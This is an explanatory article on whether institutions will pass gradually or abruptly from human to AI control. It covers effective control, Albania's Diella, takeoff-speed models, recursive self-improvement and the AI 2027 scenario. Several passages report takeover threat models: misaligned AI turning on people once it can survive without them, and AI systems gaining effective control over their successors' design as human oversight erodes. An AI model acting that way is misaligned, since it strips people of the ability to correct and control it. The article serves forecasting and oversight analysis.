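# The transition from human-led to AI-dominated institutions: gradual or abrupt, and how it has been forecast

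## What it means for an institution to pass from people to AI systems

People run the governments, firms, courts and markets that decide how a society taxes, lends, punishes and builds. Many of these institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from large amounts of data to write, predict and recommend. Some researchers expect AI systems to eventually make most of the important decisions in these institutions. Others expect that change to take decades, and some doubt it will happen at all. Part of the disagreement is about technology, and part arises because forecasters who write of a "gradual" or "sudden" transition often mean different changes.

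An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles through which people decide and act together, such as a ministry, a court, a firm or a market. An institution outlasts its staff, so a tax office is still the same office after everyone who worked there has retired. A change in who decides can therefore be hard to see from outside, because the name and building stay the same.

### Formal authority and effective control

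Formal authority is the right to make decisions under the law or an organisation's rules. Effective control is the ability to determine in practice what an institution decides, whoever signs. Different people can hold the two, even where no computers are involved. Ministers sign hundreds of letters that civil servants drafted, and company boards approve budgets they could not have prepared themselves. The person who signs usually keeps some effective control, because she can send a draft back and the drafters write with that in mind.

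Control in this sense depends on what people could do, so it cannot always be judged from a record of what they did. A rough test is to suppose that the people responsible wanted a different decision. They have effective control, even if they seldom use it, if they would know that there was something to object to, they could agree on an alternative, and the institution would then carry it out.

An institution is AI-dominated when people can no longer determine most of its consequential decisions. An agency might renew a million permits a year by software, while its managers make 200 decisions about who qualifies, what the fee is and when to revoke a permit. By count, the software makes 99.98% of the decisions. But the managers' 200 decisions determine the results of the other million, so the agency is human-led as long as people still make them. Any measure of domination therefore has to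 weight decisions by their consequences, and reasonable people will disagree about the weights. The threshold of "most" is also a convention, because nothing special need happen when the human share falls below 50%.

### Changes that look similar

Most automation so far has taken over single tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic as examples, and points out that a calculator still needs somebody who understands when to use it. Similarly, when a pensions office computes payments by machine, its staff still choose the formula and the cases it applies to. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it can increasingly take over deciding when and how to calculate, as well as the calculation itself. If that forecast is wrong and AI never gets beyond narrow tasks, institutions will have better tools but people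 will still run them.

Power can also pass to fewer people. A minister who replaces 5,000 caseworkers with a system that follows only his instructions has taken power from the caseworkers, and probably from the claimants, but a person still determines what the agency does. Kulveit and colleagues note that debate about AI and power often focuses on this kind of concentration, which they distinguish from a handover to AI systems in which people generally lose power. Voters can remove a minister and a court can give him orders, but neither remedy helps if no human instruction would change the result. The two situations can be hard to tell apart from outside, and control of the agency could gradually pass to the system if the minister loses track of what the system does.

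Institutions also decay without AI. Courts build up backlogs, regulators come to serve the firms they regulate, and governments have revoked rights and seized property within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history but argue that such regimes still depended on people, which left people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet basic needs. People can live under such a regime for a long time before it falls. Decay alone does not mean that an institution has passed to AI systems, because people still make the bad decisions.

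### An official who approves everything

An official who decides visa applications with the help of an AI system might approve every one of its recommendations for a year. She holds all the formal authority, but her approval rate does not show whether she has effective control, because it would be 100% whether she checked each file and found the system right or never opened one.

Her working conditions are more informative. With 300 files in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. She may know the applicant only through a summary that the same system wrote, and she may have to write a justification only when she disagrees with it. Under those conditions she would probably miss a wrong recommendation, so the system is effectively making the decision. Her supervisor could test for this by including files with deliberate errors. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of oversight to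 weaken, because AI systems will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and firms that insist on strict oversight will fall behind those that do not.

People can keep control even when machines do a large share of the work, though. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that language models, AI systems that generate text, wrote most of the prose of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their report for the research organisation RAND. The researchers supplied the outlines, checked the citations, found references to papers that did not exist, and sent drafts back through dozens of rounds. They say human judgement guided all the substantive decisions. Outsiders cannot verify that, but by the researchers' account they could reject a draft and often did.

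### Albania's "AI minister"

Albania has done the opposite, giving an AI system a title but very little control. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens use e-Albania, the government's portal for online services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. The newspaper Dawn reported that he had promised Diella would take over all decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

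The legal basis fell short of what was promised. Presidential decrees of 12 and 15 September made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". When the avatar first addressed parliament, Rama gave it the floor because the decree had made it one of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

A year later Diella had no ministry building, staff or budget of its own, as ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reported. The head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, Reida Kashta, had told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, over allegations that its managers had rigged tenders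 for a criminal group. No evidence had emerged that anyone had used Diella's platform to rig tenders.

By mid-November 2026 the government was using a video of the avatar to present a new model of centralised procurement. In the script, which *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* quotes at length, Diella's task is to "contribute" to the transformation of public procurement, which is much less than deciding every tender. The script gives figures for one activity, help with the portal, at about 20,000 interactions a day.

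Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of the decrees. The judges rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published their reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), they classed Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently, and therefore neither an office-holder nor a constitutional body. They held that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to public officials, and that officials remain responsible for anything they do using AI.

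According to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, the majority found that the court had no jurisdiction to hear the case on the grounds the opposition chose, and did not finally decide whether the appointment was constitutional. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The decrees remain in force.

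The judges' principle determines who holds formal authority but not who has effective control, because an official may be fully legally responsible for a tender and still sign whatever the platform ranks first. If Albania does hand its tenders to Diella, much of the control will at first pass from officials to a smaller group of people, those who write the specifications and maintain the system. At present that group is AKSHI, working with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

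### An automated agency under a law that can change

Suppose AI software assesses every claim and answers every appeal at an agency, and no employee can alter an individual result. The legislature can still amend the statute that governs the agency.

Taken alone, this agency is AI-dominated. The larger institution, made up of the agency and the parliament that set it up, may still be human-led if parliament's power to amend the law works in practice. For that, members of parliament must learn what the agency does from a source other than its own software. A new statute must also change what the software does, which is doubtful if nobody can turn the legal text into system behaviour and check the result. The amendment must come in time to make a difference. If these conditions are met, parliament controls the agency about as well as it controls an office of human clerks, whom it does not supervise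 case by case either. Parliament has little more than formal authority if it learns of problems only through the agency's own reports or if its amendments don't change the software.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Much of the forecasting literature dates something other than a change of control. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often run together:

- capability, when a system that can do the work first exists, probably inside the company that developed it;
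- deployment, when organisations have built that capability into widely used products or workflows;
- societal transformation, when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become measurable at a significant scale.

Typically, computer scientists forecast capability, while economists forecast transformation. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gaps between stages have sometimes been long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, because software can spread almost at once through existing networks.

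Loss of control does not coincide with any of these stages. A ministry can use AI in every office and keep effective control, while a single agency can lose control years before any change appears in national statistics. Control can even be lost before AI is capable of doing the work well, since managers can hand decisions to a system that makes them badly.

### Three senses of "gradual" and "abrupt"

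A transition can be gradual or abrupt in three senses. The simplest is calendar duration, the time the change takes from start to finish. The second is the size of the largest single jump, or how much of the change happens at once. A change without large jumps is continuous, even if it is fast. The third compares the change's duration with response time, the time an institution or its overseers need to notice a change, agree on a response and carry it out.

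Even noticing a change can be slow. Sarma and colleagues recount that the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 on an annual cycle, needed two updates that October and November because AI capabilities had advanced too fast for that schedule. The Albanian case took longer. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reported that the Constitutional Court agreed on 27 November 2025 to hear the challenge in plenary session, which was eleven weeks after the first decree. The court ruled almost thirteen months after that decree and left the main question open. The delay did little harm because Diella was not yet deciding tenders. A procurement system that had started deciding them in the first week would have handled a year's worth before the ruling.

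A hypothetical benefits agency illustrates the comparison. It decides who receives support, how much, and when payments stop. People determine 90% of its consequential decisions at the start of the transition and 10% at the end. This share falls over twelve years in one version and eighteen months in the other. It falls at a constant rate in both, although real adoption is seldom that steady. A change of law takes three years, from the first proposal to new practice in the agency's offices.

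| | Fall over twelve years | Fall over eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human share per month | 0.6 percentage points | 4.4 percentage points |
| Human share reaches 50% | after 6 years | after 9 months |
| Human share when a law proposed on the first day takes effect | 70% | 10% |
| Latest date to propose a law that takes effect before the share reaches 50% | 3 years into the fall | 27 months before the fall begins |
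| Duration divided by the three years a law takes | 4 | 0.5 |

Neither version contains a jump. The human share of decisions at the faster agency never falls by more than 4.4 points in a month, which a manager might mistake for a quick software rollout. But a law proposed on the first day would take effect only after that agency had spent eighteen months at 10%, and nobody is likely to react that soon. If legislators start only once the human share has dropped to 80%, their law takes effect at the slower agency after four and a half years, when people still determine 60% of decisions. At the faster agency, it takes effect about twenty months after the fall has ended. Handing over decisions one claim at a time would not help, because any steady change that takes less than the response time would finish before the response arrived.

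A large jump can be easier to deal with than this. Suppose the human share drifts down to 70% over six years, drops to 30% in one weekend when the agency switches systems, and then drifts to 10% over six more years. The change is gradual if measured by its total length, but abrupt if measured by its largest jump. If the agency announced the switch four years ahead, the legislature would have time to stop it.

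Passing a statute takes the three years in the example, but other remedies can be quicker. A minister with the power to suspend the system by order might need only a few weeks, and even the eighteen-month fall is slow compared with that. The Albanian judges wanted public bodies to have this kind of power when data might be manipulated or compromised. A late law may also still work if the agency can rehire caseworkers and somebody remembers how to assess a claim without the software. This becomes less likely the longer the agency runs at 10%, and the change may end in lock-in, where reversing a choice is very difficult or impossible.

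## Models of how fast AI capability could rise

In the benefits agency example, people lost their share of the decisions at a fixed rate. A real agency's rate would depend partly on how quickly AI systems became able to do the work, and forecasters have built several models of that speed. They use "takeoff" to mean the rise of AI capability from roughly human level, or from large economic impact, to far beyond human level. The models describe what AI systems could do and rarely include institutions such as ministries or courts.

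### Three ways to define takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in practically every field. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed measuring the speed of AI takeoff by world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be an economic upheaval, but governments would see it in their statistics before the fastest growth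 began.

Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff speed by the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value. He counted tasks AI could do even if nobody used it for them.

Davidson, Bostrom and Christiano could each describe the same course of events differently. Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in eighteen months and reaches superintelligence a year later. Firms adopt it slowly, so world output grows by 19% a year for four years before it grows any faster. By Davidson's measure, the takeoff lasts eighteen months, which is on the short side of his forecast. Bostrom would call the year between full automation and superintelligence a moderate takeoff, and by Christiano's test the takeoff is slow.

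### How much harder the last tasks are

Davidson's forecast depends on how much more "effective compute" AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them, and on how fast effective compute grows between those two points. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all the tasks needs 10,000 times more of it. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year and might grow a hundredfold. Developers would need almost six years to close the gap at fivefold a year, and two years at a hundredfold.

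Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance to a takeoff lasting less than a year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten. He warned that these numbers were not robust. When he assumed that human-level AI needs 100,000 times less computation than his median guess, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose to 40%.

The main dispute is over the size of the gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees perhaps could not do even 20% of human work. Tripling the size of an AI model takes only about ten times more training computation, so the gap might be small. The gap could also be large, because machines can be very good at some tasks and useless at others. Davidson suggests that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that were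 far from able to automate the rest. He also concedes that the comparison with chimpanzees treats intelligence as a single scale. The history of automation seems the better guide to office work, where AI might draft letters for many years before it could run an office.

### AI that does AI research

The speed in these forecasts comes partly from feedback, in which AI systems help develop better ones that then help more. A simple model shows when this feedback speeds up progress and when the feedback fades.

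The software level is how much useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of computers. Suppose it grows as cumulative research effort raised to the power r, where a low r means good ideas run out quickly. Ten times the cumulative effort then improves software about 16-fold if r is 1.2, tenfold if r is 1 and about sixfold if r is 0.8.

Now let AI do all the research, and let the number of AI researchers rise in proportion to the software level. Each doubling of the software level takes 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort as the last one did. But the workforce is also twice as large, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, which equals 2^((1−r)/r). If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

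| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 89% | 100% | 119% |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 2 months | 6 months | 29 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 38 months | 60 months | 148 months |
| Doublings completed in the first three years | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Modest differences in r determine whether a thousandfold improvement takes three years or twelve. Over shorter periods, r matters less. If a legislature needs three years to change a law, software would be at least 16 times better by the time the law took effect, in every column of the table. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. If it were two years instead of six months, ten doublings at r = 1.2 would take about 151 months, slightly longer than the table's slowest case.

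At r = 1.2, the formula allows infinitely many doublings within 55 months, which is physically impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1.

### Estimates of r, and what the model leaves out

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues applied a version of this model to historical data in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The 22 researchers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They took central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI. They started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and had each doubling take 76% as long as the last. The pace of progress then rises tenfold in about a year and a half, at which point developers make as much progress in five weeks as they now make in a year. This assumes that AI does all the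 research from the start and that nothing else slows progress.

The data behind these estimates are weak. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

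The same doubt applies to a second parameter in the calculation, the effect of additional researchers on the speed of progress. In the simple model above, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. Chan and colleagues use an average that implies progress becomes 2.6 times as fast, although they warn that additional researchers duplicate one another's work. If speed were only proportional to the number of researchers, with r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

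The simple model also leaves out most of what researchers need besides labour, especially computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Those researchers would have to share the company's computers to test their ideas. Limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers do not know whether experiments must grow this much, because some results from small experiments carry over to large systems.

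Training time is another constraint, because a large training run can last three months or more, while the tenth doubling at r = 1.2 takes two months. Progress at that speed would have to come from training that uses less compute or from repeated improvements to an existing model. Training data may also run short in fields such as biology, where AI systems have to wait for results from the physical world. Some research tasks may also prove hard to automate.

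### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

Chan and colleagues' calculation begins when AI does all the research, which it does not do yet. Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and eight co-authors asked whether the feedback is strong enough today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more human researchers, more computing power for training or any other growth in outside inputs. That requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

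- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year;
- the response of research effort to better AI, for which they found almost no data;
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. With the values above, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

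To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain, and they think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth about 4%.

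The 9% is an average, and Cunningham's team expect recent points to be worth more than earlier ones. The threshold is uncertain too. Their return to research counts growth in all inputs, while Chan and colleagues' r counts only labour. Chan and colleagues' figure should therefore be lower, but it is higher, which shows how imprecise these measurements are. Both teams could still be right about the feedback, which may be too weak today but strong enough once AI does nearly all the research. In a July note for METR (2026), two of Cunningham's team wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

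An acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues separate the skills that improve algorithms from the broader skills that matter to the rest of the economy. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. If training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls by about half and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". A spurt in programming might do little to help AI with the work of a family court, where lawyers argue for years over whether a decision was right.

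Outsiders might not notice when the feedback became strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number passes a critical value, each improvement leads to a larger one, but the acceleration may not show for some time. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as spending on chips, while the number is still below that value.

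### What AI companies report about their own research

Much of the recent evidence comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved, up from a few per cent in early 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

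These figures need to be read with caution because code is only part of research, and a system can write 80% of the code while people make the choices that determine whether an experiment is worth running. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had done. Cunningham and colleagues report another Anthropic measure that comes closer to judgement, which compares its models' decisions about research with those of its researchers. The models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

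OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced from a September report shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise after July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers spend more either because they find the systems useful or because managers encourage their use, but spending doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 cannot solve some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

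Results from outside the companies are more modest. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions to the speedrun so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. The robot's early gains are then a poor basis for predicting how it will do higher up the tree. The six models started from a version that people had already improved many times, so few easy gains were left. These tests may also be out of date, because the companies' figures rose most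 steeply in the summer of 2026.

Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid capability gains. They suggest that once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research, governments should revise any plan that assumes a slow timeline. Anthropic's 26% figure is not directly comparable, because companies define and weight their research tasks differently.

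### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, combined many of these factors in a model it released in December 2025. The model follows a leading AI company through three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming until the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The project calls an AI system that reaches this point an automated coder. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs people for research. In the third, AI advances from that level to superintelligence.

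The original version estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extending METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It then adjusted the trend for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research. After the automated coder arrives, the outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, a comparison much like the one r measures. Faster programming helps less and less at this stage, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, and in others progress gradually stalls until the company gets more computers.

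Isshiki reported for a Japanese trade site, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, that the December version's central dates were May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, 26% of simulations went from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

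The AI Futures Project's December model forecast the automated coder three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A later update added a simpler method. Kokotajlo assumed that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If each doubling took ten months, it would take about three and a half years. His figures draw partly on the survey of Anthropic staff that Cunningham and colleagues used, so a bias in how employees judge their own speed would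 affect both analyses.

That update also made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now allows for the time needed to retrain AI systems on new algorithms. It also clarified that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments or companies might choose.

The project shortened its dates again in November 2026, in an update whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that this and other revisions followed a METR report from inside Anthropic. Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under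 50%. He worries that some forecasters are overreacting, and thinks the companies' earlier statements should have changed their minds months ago.

According to *2027*, a piece by the pseudonymous blogger therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which can mean anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous AI research, so we can infer little from the remark about Google's actual pace.

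### *AI 2027* and its authors' grading

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of how it thought institutions would act during a fast takeoff. A fictional company, OpenBrain, hands more and more of its research over to its own AI systems until its staff can barely follow the work. As the US races China, its government draws closer to the company. In the ending where the race continues, officials come to rely on the AI's advice, and both countries set up special economic zones where AI systems direct the building of a robot economy.

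Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, summarised its outcomes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could turn on people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If the developers succeed in aligning it, power goes by default to a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch. The first outcome is a handover to AI, and the second is a concentration of power among people. Alexander added that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, although Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year.

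In mid-2026 the authors judged that AI progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of their scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research at the start of the scenario, and they said their largest prediction error was about public concern over AI.

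Their predictions about institutions were less accurate than those about technology. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' projects and gives them priority for computing power by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. A percentage for the pace doesn't capture this kind of miss, because a government that hasn't acted after a year may act a month later or never. The graders also have a stake in the result, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent checks on influential models among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

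### Fast progress and slow handovers

Most institutions do work that has little in common with AI research. In spring 2026 the research group MIT FutureTech found that AI performance had risen smoothly across work tasks. This counts against the idea that AI will suddenly become able to do a whole profession's work, but it does not rule out a fast takeoff. Davidson estimated about a 15% chance of a takeoff in less than a year even if there were no sudden jumps.

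An institution passes to AI systems only if someone also puts those systems in charge of its decisions or lets it happen. If AI stayed aligned, Davidson weakly expected the share of tasks AI could do to rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, and the share it actually did to take about ten. He cited the usual delays in adopting technology, resistance from workers and caution about letting machines decide. People can also slow the technology itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

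AI companies are the likely exception, because Davidson expected them to use AI in their own research almost as soon as it was capable of doing the work. Chan and colleagues warn that as staff take less part in that research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find mistakes. A company's board might then keep its formal authority while the current AI system gained effective control over the design of the next one. Ministries and courts that buy their AI from such a company would depend on decisions that people no longer made, even if their own procedures had hardly changed.

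A fast takeoff would allow an abrupt transition to AI-dominated institutions but would not guarantee one. If AI became able to do all of a benefits agency's work within eighteen months, the agency could hand over its decisions to AI before the legislature could respond, but it could also keep its caseworkers for another ten years. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare safeguards in advance because normal policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun. An agency could also change abruptly during a slow takeoff if a minister ordered it to switch to existing AI software over a single weekend.

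## Why adoption lags behind capability, and when it does not

Most organisations need years to make a new technology pay, although a minister can order an agency to change its software over a weekend. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through organisations, is slow partly because it includes the reorganisation needed to use the technology. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system that assesses claims as well as its staff do. Managers have to rewrite job descriptions and the procedure for disputed claims. Lawyers have to settle who pays when the system wrongly refuses a customer. Auditors need records they can check, and the remaining staff have to learn to spot errors in work they no longer do themselves. Until this is done, the insurer pays for the new system and for most of the old way of working.

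### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The best-known example of delayed adoption is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

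In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts. They saved some fuel, but the machines had to stay near the shafts, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. The larger gains came once engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Making these changes usually meant building a new factory, so an owner whose steam plant still ran well had good reason to wait.

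An office that drafts letters with AI but still requires the same three signatures has changed its tools without reorganizing its work, as factories did when they replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old drive shafts.

### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

The American telephone company AT&T had less reason to delay than the factory owners, since it made its own equipment and had plenty of capital. In its early decades, operators connected every call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889. According to the Richmond Fed, he offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's family of telephone companies, but got no reply. Bell's managers valued the operators' flexibility and disliked making customers dial their own calls.

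*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces AT&T's shift from telephone operators to dial service. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The company replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

Part of the first thirty years' delay was technical, because AT&T's early trials found no real savings over manual service. The rest arose because the business was built around operators. They also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number, and a machine that only connected calls did none of this. AT&T had to issue new handsets, numbers and directories, rewire its exchanges, hire mechanics, teach customers to dial and get regulators to approve new prices. Callers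 in large cities asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only numbers, so the company added letters to let callers dial the start of the name.

Market size explains most of the pattern of adoption over the next sixty years. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so an exchange area with 2,000 subscribers has about 2 million possible connections and one with 45,000 has just over 1 billion. Manual service became very complicated in big cities, so automatic switching saved a lot of money there and little in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least partly automated, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

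The change was much faster in any one place. Most of the cities that switched were small enough to move every customer to dial at once, and the number of operators there then fell by nearly half. National figures would still show a gradual change over 59 years. A handover to AI across thousands of local agencies could look equally gradual in national statistics, even though each agency's staff and claimants experienced it as sudden.

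AT&T is a single case, and an unusual one, because as a regulated monopoly it had few competitors pushing it to automate sooner. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that its regulators' pricing rules gave it a reason to spend on equipment. They also note that automating the state-run telephone systems took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. Other technologies have spread quickly. Farmers soon adopted hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions, and doctors took up vaccines and antibiotics without reorganising their practices. On this account, a technology spreads faster when fewer other tasks depend on the one it changes.

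AI might avoid some of AT&T's trouble. A mechanical switch couldn't help a caller who had forgotten a number, but an AI system that understands speech could help that caller as well as connect, time and bill the call. The more of an existing job a system can do, the less an organisation has to change to use it, though it would still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes.

### AI as a normal technology

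The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most influential case for a slow transition in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies did, and they expect its effects to be profound. They restated the argument that September in a guide for their newsletter of the same name.

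Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that AI affects society when people use it, and that a new capability must first pass through four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, but Narayanan and Kapoor call that deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on people using the model. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

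The same example also counts against them. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose automatically when to use a thinking model, and by their own account this raised use dramatically. A single product decision produced an increase that a year of user learning had not. Use could jump in the same way wherever many offices rely on one supplier's platform.

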